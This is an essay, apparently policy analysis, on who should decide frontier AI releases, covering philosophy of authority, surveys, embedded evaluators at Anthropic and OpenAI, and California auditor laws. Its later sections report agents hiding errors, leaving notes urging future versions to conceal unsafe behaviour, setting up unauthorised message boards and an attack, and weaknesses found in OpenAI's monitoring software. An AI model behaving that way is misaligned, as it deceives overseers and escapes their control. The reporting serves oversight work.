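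Few people ever consent to their government either, so Estlund uses a different test. He thinks a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable to all of them, except those whose objections carry no moral weight, such as people who believe their own race should rule the others. A claim to expertise can fail this test even when it is true. Estlund suggests that even if the pope really did know God's will, that wouldn't permit anyone to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Similarly, a developer's chief scientist may be right that a model is safe, but a nurse could reasonably doubt him because he owns shares in the company, and her objection would carry moral weight.

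Knowledge still matters on this view. Estlund argues that if fairness were all that mattered, flipping a coin would be as good as holding an election, since everyone would be equally unable to change the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial, where a guilty verdict binds the jailer even when the jury got it wrong, partly because trials are much better than chance at finding out who did it. On his account, authority belongs to a procedure that tends to reach good decisions and that reasonable people can accept, even if a small group of experts would do better.

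The economist Bryan Caplan found this unconvincing. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he wrote that someone who can truthfully say "because I know best" has a much more satisfactory claim than someone who can only say "because there are more of us". He also thought that Estlund's test was close to circular, which is a fair worry because whoever decides which doubts are reasonable can get almost any result. Estlund had already agreed, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate. He denied only that knowing best is enough to make someone a legitimate boss, which could be true even if Caplan is right that knowledge is a better claim than numbers.

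### A right to competent decision-makers

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, also starts from juries but reaches a different conclusion. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he imagines juries that convict a defendant after ignoring the evidence, or because they believe a bizarre conspiracy theory. The defendant could justly complain, even if every juror had been properly selected. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to lose their liberty, property or prospects because of an incompetent body's decisions, and he thinks electorates often violate that right.

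Brennan can agree that knowing more doesn't give anyone authority over others, since he claims that knowing too little disqualifies people from holding it. An official who shuts down a model because he misread a test report wrongs the company and its customers, even if voters support him. By the same reasoning, executives who launch a model without understanding their own test results wrong the people they put at risk.

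Brennan discusses a council of citizens who have passed a competence exam and can veto laws but not make them. An AI version might be a panel of proven testers who could block a release but never order one. This would limit the damage arrogant experts could do. But a veto is still power over other people, including a patient who would have benefited from the blocked model.

The best objection to Brennan's voter exam concerns who writes it. Estlund thinks that any official ranking of citizens by wisdom invites reasonable objections, which an equal vote avoids. The people who pass might also share the examiners' blind spots, as might people certified to evaluate AI. Brennan can correctly answer that ordinary voters have blind spots too, often worse ones, but this supports better procedures as much as it supports having fewer voters.

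Estlund and Brennan disagree less about frontier AI than about elections, because hardly anyone wants a referendum on every model. A legislature could set up an agency, require applicants for its testing jobs to find planted faults, and let courts overturn careless decisions. The legislature's vote would give the agency the authority that Estlund thinks expertise doesn't confer. Testing the applicants would also do much to ensure the competence that Brennan thinks people are owed.

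### When it is reasonable to defer

Joseph Raz offered a more practical test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, you should accept someone's directives if you are more likely to do what you already have good reason to do by following them than by working it out yourself. The directive then replaces your own judgment instead of being one more thing to weigh. An executive who follows an evaluator only when he already agrees with her gains little from her being better at the job. Raz also accepted that on some matters, such as choosing a spouse, it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide well.

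Suppose a minister wants to know whether a model can break into hospital networks. With invented numbers, say he would answer such questions correctly 60% of the time on his own. A good evaluator would be right 85% of the time, so he should defer to her. But another evaluator is persuasive and right only 40% of the time. If the minister picks between them by flipping a coin, he will be right 62.5% of the time, barely more often than on his own. If he picks the good one less than about 44% of the time, perhaps because the bad one is more famous, he would do better on his own.

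*Authority and Expertise* makes a similar point about experts in politics. Their authority is supposed to make up for other people's unreliability, so it is justified only if obeying them doesn't create very similar problems. A minister who is as bad at judging evaluators as at judging models gains little by relying on them. This is another reason to test evaluators with planted faults, because a minister who can't assess a model can still read an evaluator's score on the test.

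Raz's test explains less well why anyone should have to obey. *Political Authority and Expertise* reports the philosopher Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz doesn't distinguish clearly enough between expertise and legitimate authority. If you ignore an excellent financial adviser, you may be foolish, but you haven't disobeyed her, and she has no right to make you comply. The paper also argues that political decisions often involve complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. Both points seem right. Raz's test can help executives and officials decide whose findings to trust, but something else has to explain why a company must accept an order to stop.

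### Technical questions and questions of value

An expert deserves deference only on the subject she knows. A decision to release a model usually involves both technical questions, such as how likely a failure is, and questions of value, such as how much risk a company may impose and on whom.

The model discussed earlier can break into a corporate network with a little help from its user. The company could launch it in January or spend three months improving the safeguards. Evaluators might estimate that a January launch carries a 1.2% chance of an attack that does $20 billion of damage to hospitals and their patients, and that waiting would cut the chance to 0.5%. Waiting would cost the company $200 million.

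Producing the 1.2% figure is a technical job for people who can measure what the model does and who know how criminals choose their targets and how long hospitals take to fix security holes. A senator's or founder's hunch about the figure is of little use.

Waiting would reduce the expected damage by 0.7% of $20 billion, or $140 million. An official who counts every dollar equally would allow the launch, because waiting costs more than it saves. A colleague might point out that the company's shareholders chose to take the risk and the hospitals didn't. If she counts the hospitals' losses double, waiting saves the equivalent of $280 million, and she would order the delay. Both officials accept the same test results, so repeating the tests wouldn't settle their disagreement unless the results changed.

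| Chance of an attack after a January launch | Expected damage avoided by waiting | Decision if all losses count equally | Decision if the hospitals' losses count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $60 million | Launch | Launch |
| 1.2% | $140 million | Launch | Wait |
| 2.0% | $300 million | Wait | Wait |

The officials disagree only when the chance of an attack is between 1% and 1.5%. If the evaluators estimate that it is outside that range, both officials make the same decision, so good technical work can end some but not all political arguments.

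Evaluators have no special claim to decide how much the hospitals' losses should count, because years of testing models don't make anyone better at answering such questions, and reasonable people don't agree about who is better at it. This holds even if the questions have right answers, as Estlund thinks at least some do.

In practice the two kinds of question are hard to separate. An evaluator who reports "no serious risk" has already decided what counts as serious. If she rounds 1.2% up to 2% to be safe, she has in effect chosen the delay for both officials, and they may never find out. It would be better to give them her estimate, its range and the assumptions behind it, and let them decide what is acceptable. Officials should also have a say before testing starts, because the choice between testing for fraud and testing for biological weapons depends partly on which harms matter most.

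### The claims of owners and executives

A developer's executives know the system, lose money if it fails badly, and can switch it off within minutes. They sometimes use that power well. Hatheway (2026) recounts in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos because of cybersecurity risks. A regulator that had to gather evidence and hold a hearing would surely have taken longer.

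But Hatheway also sees the case as a warning that the public is relying on the discretion of a few executives, and argues that a safety regime can't depend on who happens to be chief executive. A different chief executive with the same test results might have launched.

Limited liability weakens the argument that owners bear the losses, because shareholders generally can't lose more than they invested. If a company worth $50 billion causes $200 billion of damage, other people bear at least $150 billion of it. The owners keep the profits if the launch goes well, so they have a reason to accept risks that would look terrible to the hospitals in the earlier example.

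Wealth doesn't measure judgment very well either. Some rich people inherited their money. A founder's fortune is some evidence that she can build a company, but luck and timing matter a lot. She may be rich because she took a reckless gamble that paid off, while hundreds of people who took similar gambles lost everything and never became famous. Her wealth doesn't show whether she can interpret a biological test, let alone how much danger she may impose on strangers.

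Owning a model gives someone a good claim to keep it off the market, since a company that never launches a model may disappoint its customers but usually wrongs nobody. Ownership gives a much weaker claim to launch it, just as owning a car doesn't entitle anyone to drive it through a crowd. For this reason, and because they can act quickly, executives should be able to stop a model without asking permission, though withdrawing one that hospitals already depend on is more complicated. Executives have a much weaker claim to make the final decision to release a model, and a founder's voting control doesn't strengthen it.

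### The claims of public office

An official's claim to decide depends on public authorisation, not on competence. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff (2014) argues that people ought to obey a democratic law because everyone had an equal say in making it, and that disobeying it fails to respect their equality. This would explain why a billionaire with a doctorate in computer science has to obey an inspector who has neither wealth nor a doctorate.

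Public office also brings the power to compel, which matters even for developers who want to be careful. A company that delays a launch by three months may lose customers to one that doesn't. No single company can make both wait, but a government can, at least if both are within its jurisdiction.

An official's right to decide has limits. Officials have authority only as far as the law grants it, so a minister who telephones an executive and asks her to withdraw a model is using influence rather than authority. The risks also extend to people who had no part in authorising the official. A criminal could use a model launched in San Francisco to attack a hospital in Lisbon, whose patients have no vote in California. Neither election nor presidential appointment tests whether someone can understand a risk estimate. On Estlund's account, this weakness affects the official's authority as well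 as the results, because people would have little obligation to obey a procedure that did no better than chance.

Government review isn't automatically independent either. Hatheway writes that in May 2026 the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to plan how the government would vet new models. Under one option, the National Security Agency and two other security offices would oversee the reviews, and a review wouldn't necessarily block a model's release. Hatheway objects that a group designed with the companies under review can't be independent of them, and that security officials would cover too few of the public's concerns. She would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own funding and computing power. Such institutes could supply good evidence, but someone in office would still have to act on it.

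### Reputation as a substitute for quality

Ministers, executives and journalists who can't judge an expert's work often rely on the expert's reputation. Even specialists who can judge the work seem to do so. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Nobel and novice*, an experiment on peer review, in which researchers assess a paper for a journal before publication.

In an experiment, the editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review a paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, two economists at Chapman University in California who also helped write up the experiment. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was early in his career and had 42. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so the names couldn't affect who agreed to take part. Reviewers then received the same manuscript with only Smith's name,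 only Inoua's name or no name. Nobody had posted the paper online, so reviewers couldn't look up the authors there.

In that comparison, 313 reviewers sent in reports, with these recommendations:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Accept, or accept after minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name also made reviewers more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although the data was the same. In another part of the experiment, the invitation to review named one of the authors. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when it named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua.

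A gap of more than 40 percentage points is very large for the effect of an author's name on reviewers who had the whole paper. If Nobel laureates write better papers on average, the name would be useful evidence to someone who had seen only the title. The reviewers can't all have judged the paper correctly, but the experiment can't show which of them did, because nobody had an independent measure of its quality.

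It also involved only one paper and one very famous man, and other kinds of prestige may matter less. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts and found little sign that an author's country or university affected the ratings. But *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names were more likely to favour famous authors, top universities and top companies. The computing result is probably closer to frontier AI, where a few companies and researchers are very well known.

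A regulator could guard against this by removing the names from evaluators' reports before specialists score the methods and evidence. There are so few evaluators that the specialists would sometimes guess who wrote a report. Removing the names would still cost almost nothing, and an unknown team with a good test might get a fairer hearing.

### What surveys have asked the public

If authority depends partly on what people can reasonably accept, public opinion is relevant. Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in California in June and July 2025 for the *Carnegie California AI Survey*. Of these, 77% agreed that the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems and explain how they will prevent harm. Jefferson Public Radio reports a similar result from spring 2026. In the 2025 survey, 72% also agreed that organisations investing in AI should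 help establish guidelines for its safe use, and 67% thought that making AI safe needed a nationwide effort by civil society, industry, government and universities.

People could agree with more than one of these statements. At least 49% must have agreed with both the one about government tests and the one about industry guidelines, since 77% and 72% add up to 149%. The survey is good evidence that Californians want testing and don't want to exclude companies, but it doesn't show whom they would back if the government and a company disagreed about a launch.

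California also tried a more open-ended method in May 2026, when it invited every resident to discuss AI through a programme called Engaged California. It asked how people saw AI affecting their work and the economy, and what the government should do about it (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026, *California wants to hear from you*). The state planned to follow this with live discussions in a smaller group that reflected its workforce (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*). The three themes with the most support in the state's October report were making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*).

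All of these call for somebody to check on the companies, but none specifies who. Participants in the open stage had volunteered, so they may have had stronger feelings about AI than their neighbours. They were also answering a question about jobs and the economy, so their answers are a poor guide to whether they would prefer a state agency or a private auditor to inspect a model for biological risks.

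A June survey by the polling company Verasight (2026) found that 81% of Americans would let the federal government block the release of risky AI systems. Only 49% said that the government rather than tech companies should have the final say on safety standards, and only 30% trusted the government more than leading developers to judge whether a model was safe. These answers may be consistent, since someone can want the government to have the power to stop a release without believing that its staff are the best people to test the model.

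Many Americans distrust tech companies as well as the government. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), 71% said they didn't trust big tech companies at all to act in society's interest over data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. In May, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. People who distrust both companies and government might prefer an independent body, but they might distrust that body too once they learned who ran it.

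Surveys are better evidence about what people value than about what is likely to happen. In the Carnegie survey, 65% counted fraud and spam among their biggest worries about AI, and 38% counted chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Officials should take those worries seriously when deciding which harms to test for, but the percentages don't measure how likely either harm is. The pollsters also didn't ask people to accept a trade-off, such as waiting three months for a useful medical tool in return for a slightly lower chance of an attack.

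The most direct answer comes from a September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), in which Americans tended to say that companies and the government should manage AI together. But "together" could mean that engineers estimate the danger and elected officials set the limit, or that executives and ministers negotiate over every launch.

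## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to invite outside evaluators in without being legally required to. These embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, with some of an employee's access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it expected them to observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about those models and talk directly to staff. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and tell the public about incidents.

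### Why evaluators want to see a model in training

Developers used to call in outside testers mostly when a model was nearly ready to launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. By then it may be too late to learn some important things.

Suppose a model learns partway through training to fake its results on difficult tasks. The developer notices and trains it against this until it sees no more faking. An outside tester who gets the finished model sees good behaviour, but the model may have stopped faking results or may now do so only when it thinks nobody will notice. An evaluator inside the company would have a much better chance of telling which, because she could compare checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from before and after the fix and read the examples the developer trained it on.

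Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models scheme against their developers, calls this kind of work a training-run assessment. It covers the checkpoints, the model's attempts at its training tasks, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to do these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea, but some of OpenAI's own findings support it. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone who tested only the finished model might never have learned of these notes.

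Training records also help outsiders interpret good results. John Steidley of Palisade Research has pointed out that outsiders need them to find out whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance. A high score would mean much less if the developer had done so.

Testing just before launch also misses what a model does while only the company is using it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. TecnoAndroid reports that many safety researchers think outside observers working permanently at OpenAI could have prevented that attack. It's hard to be sure, since OpenAI's own staff were already there and didn't prevent it. But several OpenAI researchers later told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An outsider talking to those researchers in June would have had a reasonable chance of hearing about it, and less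 reason than an employee to ignore it.

### What Anthropic has arranged

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay, which prompted Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Later that month Anthropic signed up the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it knows how they use it but also has a commercial interest in AI companies doing well.

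The more important arrangement came on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the terms. Anthropic's staff may talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture (their internal design) are off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted.

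These terms followed an argument over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic later became more flexible. The fear is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. If a new design made a model's written reasoning a poorer guide to its behaviour, METR would want to know, and a rule against discussing architecture could make that harder to find out.

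Only METR has this much access. Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and won't need approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions.

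Anthropic has set four conditions for evaluators of frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes noticing when a test has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to behave well. Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is too generous, because regulators can send examiners without the bank's consent, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

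### What Google, Meta and xAI have done

Google and Meta have let METR test their unreleased models from outside the companies. In February and March 2026, they, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, in a trial described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

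xAI didn't take part in that trial. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's essay, and all three companies signed the White House agreement on independent evaluations (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories). None of the three appears to have announced embedded evaluators of its own.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

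| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would catch them | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after possible redactions |
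| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings, after possible redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and thezvi quotes Apollo's account of what it may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it couldn't answer.

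Another rule covers what Apollo's team learns in conversation. If an engineer mentions that a manager ignored a warning about a model in training, for example, Apollo can't publish that unless it confirms the story independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a fair reason, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But a company can also decline because the story is embarrassing, and readers who learn only that OpenAI declined to attest to something can't judge how serious it was.

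METR will set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected and the access the two agree on. METR and OpenAI have reached only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. METR had proposed that researchers ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

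Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for it. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's founders care about more than money, although they may have hoped for a better offer. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI makes it a poor choice as the only body to vouch for the company, though it doesn't make Goodfire's work less useful for finding out what a model is doing.

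### What the critics say

Most of the objections concern whom the evaluators can talk to. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an evaluator's team and chooses which staff the team may meet. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This rule would probably deter an employee with a complaint about her manager.

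Who picks the interviewees can affect whether evaluators find a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people work on a model and five of them know about a serious problem. If the evaluators interview ten people at random, they have about a 42% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the ten, it can reduce that chance to zero without lying. Apollo can suggest people to interview, which helps if it already knows who is likely to have seen something.

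Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, the office chat service. This is a good objection because official documents record what a company decided, but an argument about whether a test was fair may exist only in a chat between two engineers. Access to these messages would also help METR with its own assessment, since it could use complaints in them to decide which of thousands of training records to open.

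OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to talk to other employees and that there is a process for having OpenAI confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

That seems to be true of the models, and OpenAI did all of this voluntarily. But it falls short of what Altman promised, because employees don't usually need clearance to talk to a colleague. thezvi, who welcomed the choice of evaluators, noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its White House commitments and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

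OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety has added to the suspicion. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI dismissed him, they lost an insider who knew how to find what they needed. The three employees later said they were worried that the company was retreating from embedded evaluation, and Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He is unusually well placed to judge what evaluators need from a developer, but he also has a grievance against OpenAI. The three employees' worries don't establish why OpenAI dismissed them.

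### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR had already tried a short embedded evaluation in the summer. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the difficulties openly, which makes it the best available evidence on how well such arrangements work.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July for a two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total. They had agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had concealed anything. OpenAI had asked for one of the questions. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well the company had investigated the attack, whether its planned fixes would work or how the agents' behaviour had arisen in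 training. METR thinks a full investigation should answer that last question and could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Selecting transcripts that way could easily make the agents look more uniformly bent on attack than they were. METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of them already in the first set. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Few outside evaluators manage to check whether a company has handed over nearly everything, and every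 agreement should leave time for that check.

METR couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't question it either. METR could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. The team did talk in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

#### AI agents as investigators

Three people had six days to review over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but their judgment was much worse than that of human researchers. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was deceptive. Some of the errors went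 unnoticed for a while, and METR expects that others remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the unauthorised activity under investigation. METR noticed no case in which the model lied about the transcripts but couldn't rule this out. Greenblatt called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge blamed the field for relying on flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

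METR could have tested the analysis agents by inserting a few invented events into the transcripts and counting how many the agents reported, which would have given readers an error rate. Using another company's model would have reduced the worry about collusion, but OpenAI might well have refused to let a rival's software read its transcripts. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers might have satisfied both sides, though it would probably have been worse at the analysis.

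#### Credits, redactions and good relations

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run the company's models. TNW complained that OpenAI was the subject of the investigation, its funder and the supplier of its tool. The credits are probably a smaller problem than OpenAI's control over how fast the team could work, because METR doesn't keep them as income and would have had no use for them without the investigation. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the analysis agents could process each minute from 40 million tokens (pieces of words) on the first visit to 400 million on the last. A less cooperative company could have kept the original limit and blamed a shortage of computers.

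OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version included more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed the draft's emphasis and tone.

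METR wrote in a footnote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. METR may have softened its wording so that there would be more investigations like this one. Its motive would be much better than that of an auditor in Gujarat who might soften a report to keep a fee, but readers would get a gentler report in either case.

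METR deserves credit for admitting this. As with an auditor who discloses that she owns shares in the company she audits, its unfavourable findings are more trustworthy than its mild descriptions.

### The evaluators' money and staff

METR depends on donations from foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation would have cost less than 1% of that, so METR could afford to buy its own credits, at least for a few investigations a year.

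Outside evaluation is limited more by a shortage of people than of money. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff. If all six people at Anthropic come from that group, they make up about a quarter of it, before METR assigns anyone to OpenAI. Apollo's agreement gives a sense of what adequate staffing might involve. Six people working for four months is roughly 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Giving five developers teams of six would require 30 people, more than METR's whole technical staff.

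Donations don't remove intellectual bias, and METR warns in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI. The best safeguard is probably to publish enough of the methods and evidence for sceptics to check, though redactions make this harder. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, even if they wouldn't lead the evaluation. This rule is stricter than the one Brundage and colleagues proposed for audit teams.

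METR has also criticised companies that gave it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems that do AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One complaint was that Anthropic had relied on a survey with too small a sample. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This is only one case, and Anthropic could have had many reasons, but it suggests that companies don't always shut out evaluators that criticise them.

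### When an evaluator finds a problem

A test of OpenAI's monitoring system shows how little an evaluator can currently do with a finding. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two used OpenAI's devices, had an escort on site, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

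Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to evade it. But while outsiders know that two skilled people found serious problems, they have only OpenAI's word that it patched the vulnerabilities affecting its working safeguards, because METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. An agreement could fix this with little extra work by letting the same evaluators return a month later and try again.

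The announced terms don't let the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI pause a training run or delay a launch. A report after four months may also come too late. If Apollo's team found in its second week that a model was hiding its mistakes, OpenAI could keep using it until the final report appeared. The agreements should at least require evaluators to report urgent findings to the company's board within a day, so that directors can't later claim they weren't told.

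An evaluator can also quit and explain why in public, as far as its confidentiality terms allow. This is a real threat to a company that has advertised its openness. But the evaluator can do this only once, and afterward it can no longer see what the company is doing. The company could then invite a more agreeable replacement, unless a law required it to accept an evaluator it hadn't chosen. California's November proposals would partly do this by making continuing outside assessment compulsory.

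## Laws and standards on who may audit frontier AI

A law that requires a developer to accept an outside evaluator must specify who qualifies. Few governments have tried. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on checking AI systems and found that 90 relied on self-assessment. Only 30 allowed for an independent third party, and some of those let the company choose self-assessment instead. Governments that did call for outsiders had mostly borrowed the idea from bank supervision or data protection.

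California is the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq. Its two laws of September 2026 recognise auditors in different ways, and the state's November proposals would add another way.

### Four kinds of official recognition

| Form | What the authority does | What happens to an auditor without it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Records who the auditor is and how it works | Depends on the law, which may forbid the work |
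| Accreditation | Checks that the auditor is competent for named tasks | Can usually work, though customers may not accept the results |
| Designation | Gives a body a particular status or role | Can't claim the status |
| Licensing | Permits the work, usually on conditions | Breaks the law by doing the work |

The data protection commissioner of Dubai's financial centre accredits the bodies that certify AI systems, using powers the commissioner already had.

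People use the terms for official approval loosely. Governor Newsom's order on the California laws refers to "certifying" independent verification organizations (IVOs), but under the enacted text the state designates them. Registration in California will be compulsory for some work, so, like a licence, it will exclude unregistered firms from that work. But a licence normally requires proof of ability, and registration in California requires almost none.

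### Registering under AB 1405

Tidewater is a hypothetical new firm in Oakland. Its founders are a biologist, a security engineer and a manager who left OpenAI in June 2028. They want to check whether developers follow the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires them to publish.

The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) applies to a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the controls and procedures that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. Tidewater's plan fits that definition, but a contract to measure how well a model can hack probably wouldn't if no legal duty is involved. Some of the best-known evaluators might therefore do much of their current work without registering.

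To register, Tidewater sends the state's Government Operations Agency its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certificates it holds and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It also sends its standard operating procedure, which must name the standards it applies and give the basis for any claims about its accuracy. It pays a fee that covers the agency's costs. It does not have to find a planted fault, and the text sets no minimum level of skill for registration. The agency must publish a statement that registration "does not constitute recommendation or endorsement", which is wise because customers could easily assume otherwise.

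The law requires more of Tidewater once it starts an audit. The people it assigns must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary to competently perform the audit". The rule is sensible for a team, but Tidewater judges its own compliance, at least until someone complains.

#### Conflicts of interest

Suppose OpenAI hires Tidewater in January 2029. The former manager left OpenAI in June 2028, and the law bars her from the audit if OpenAI employed her in the previous 12 months "in a position involving material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject matter". If she ran the company's hacking tests, she can't audit them until June 2029. She could audit OpenAI's biological safeguards immediately if she had no part in them, and she could work on an audit of Anthropic.

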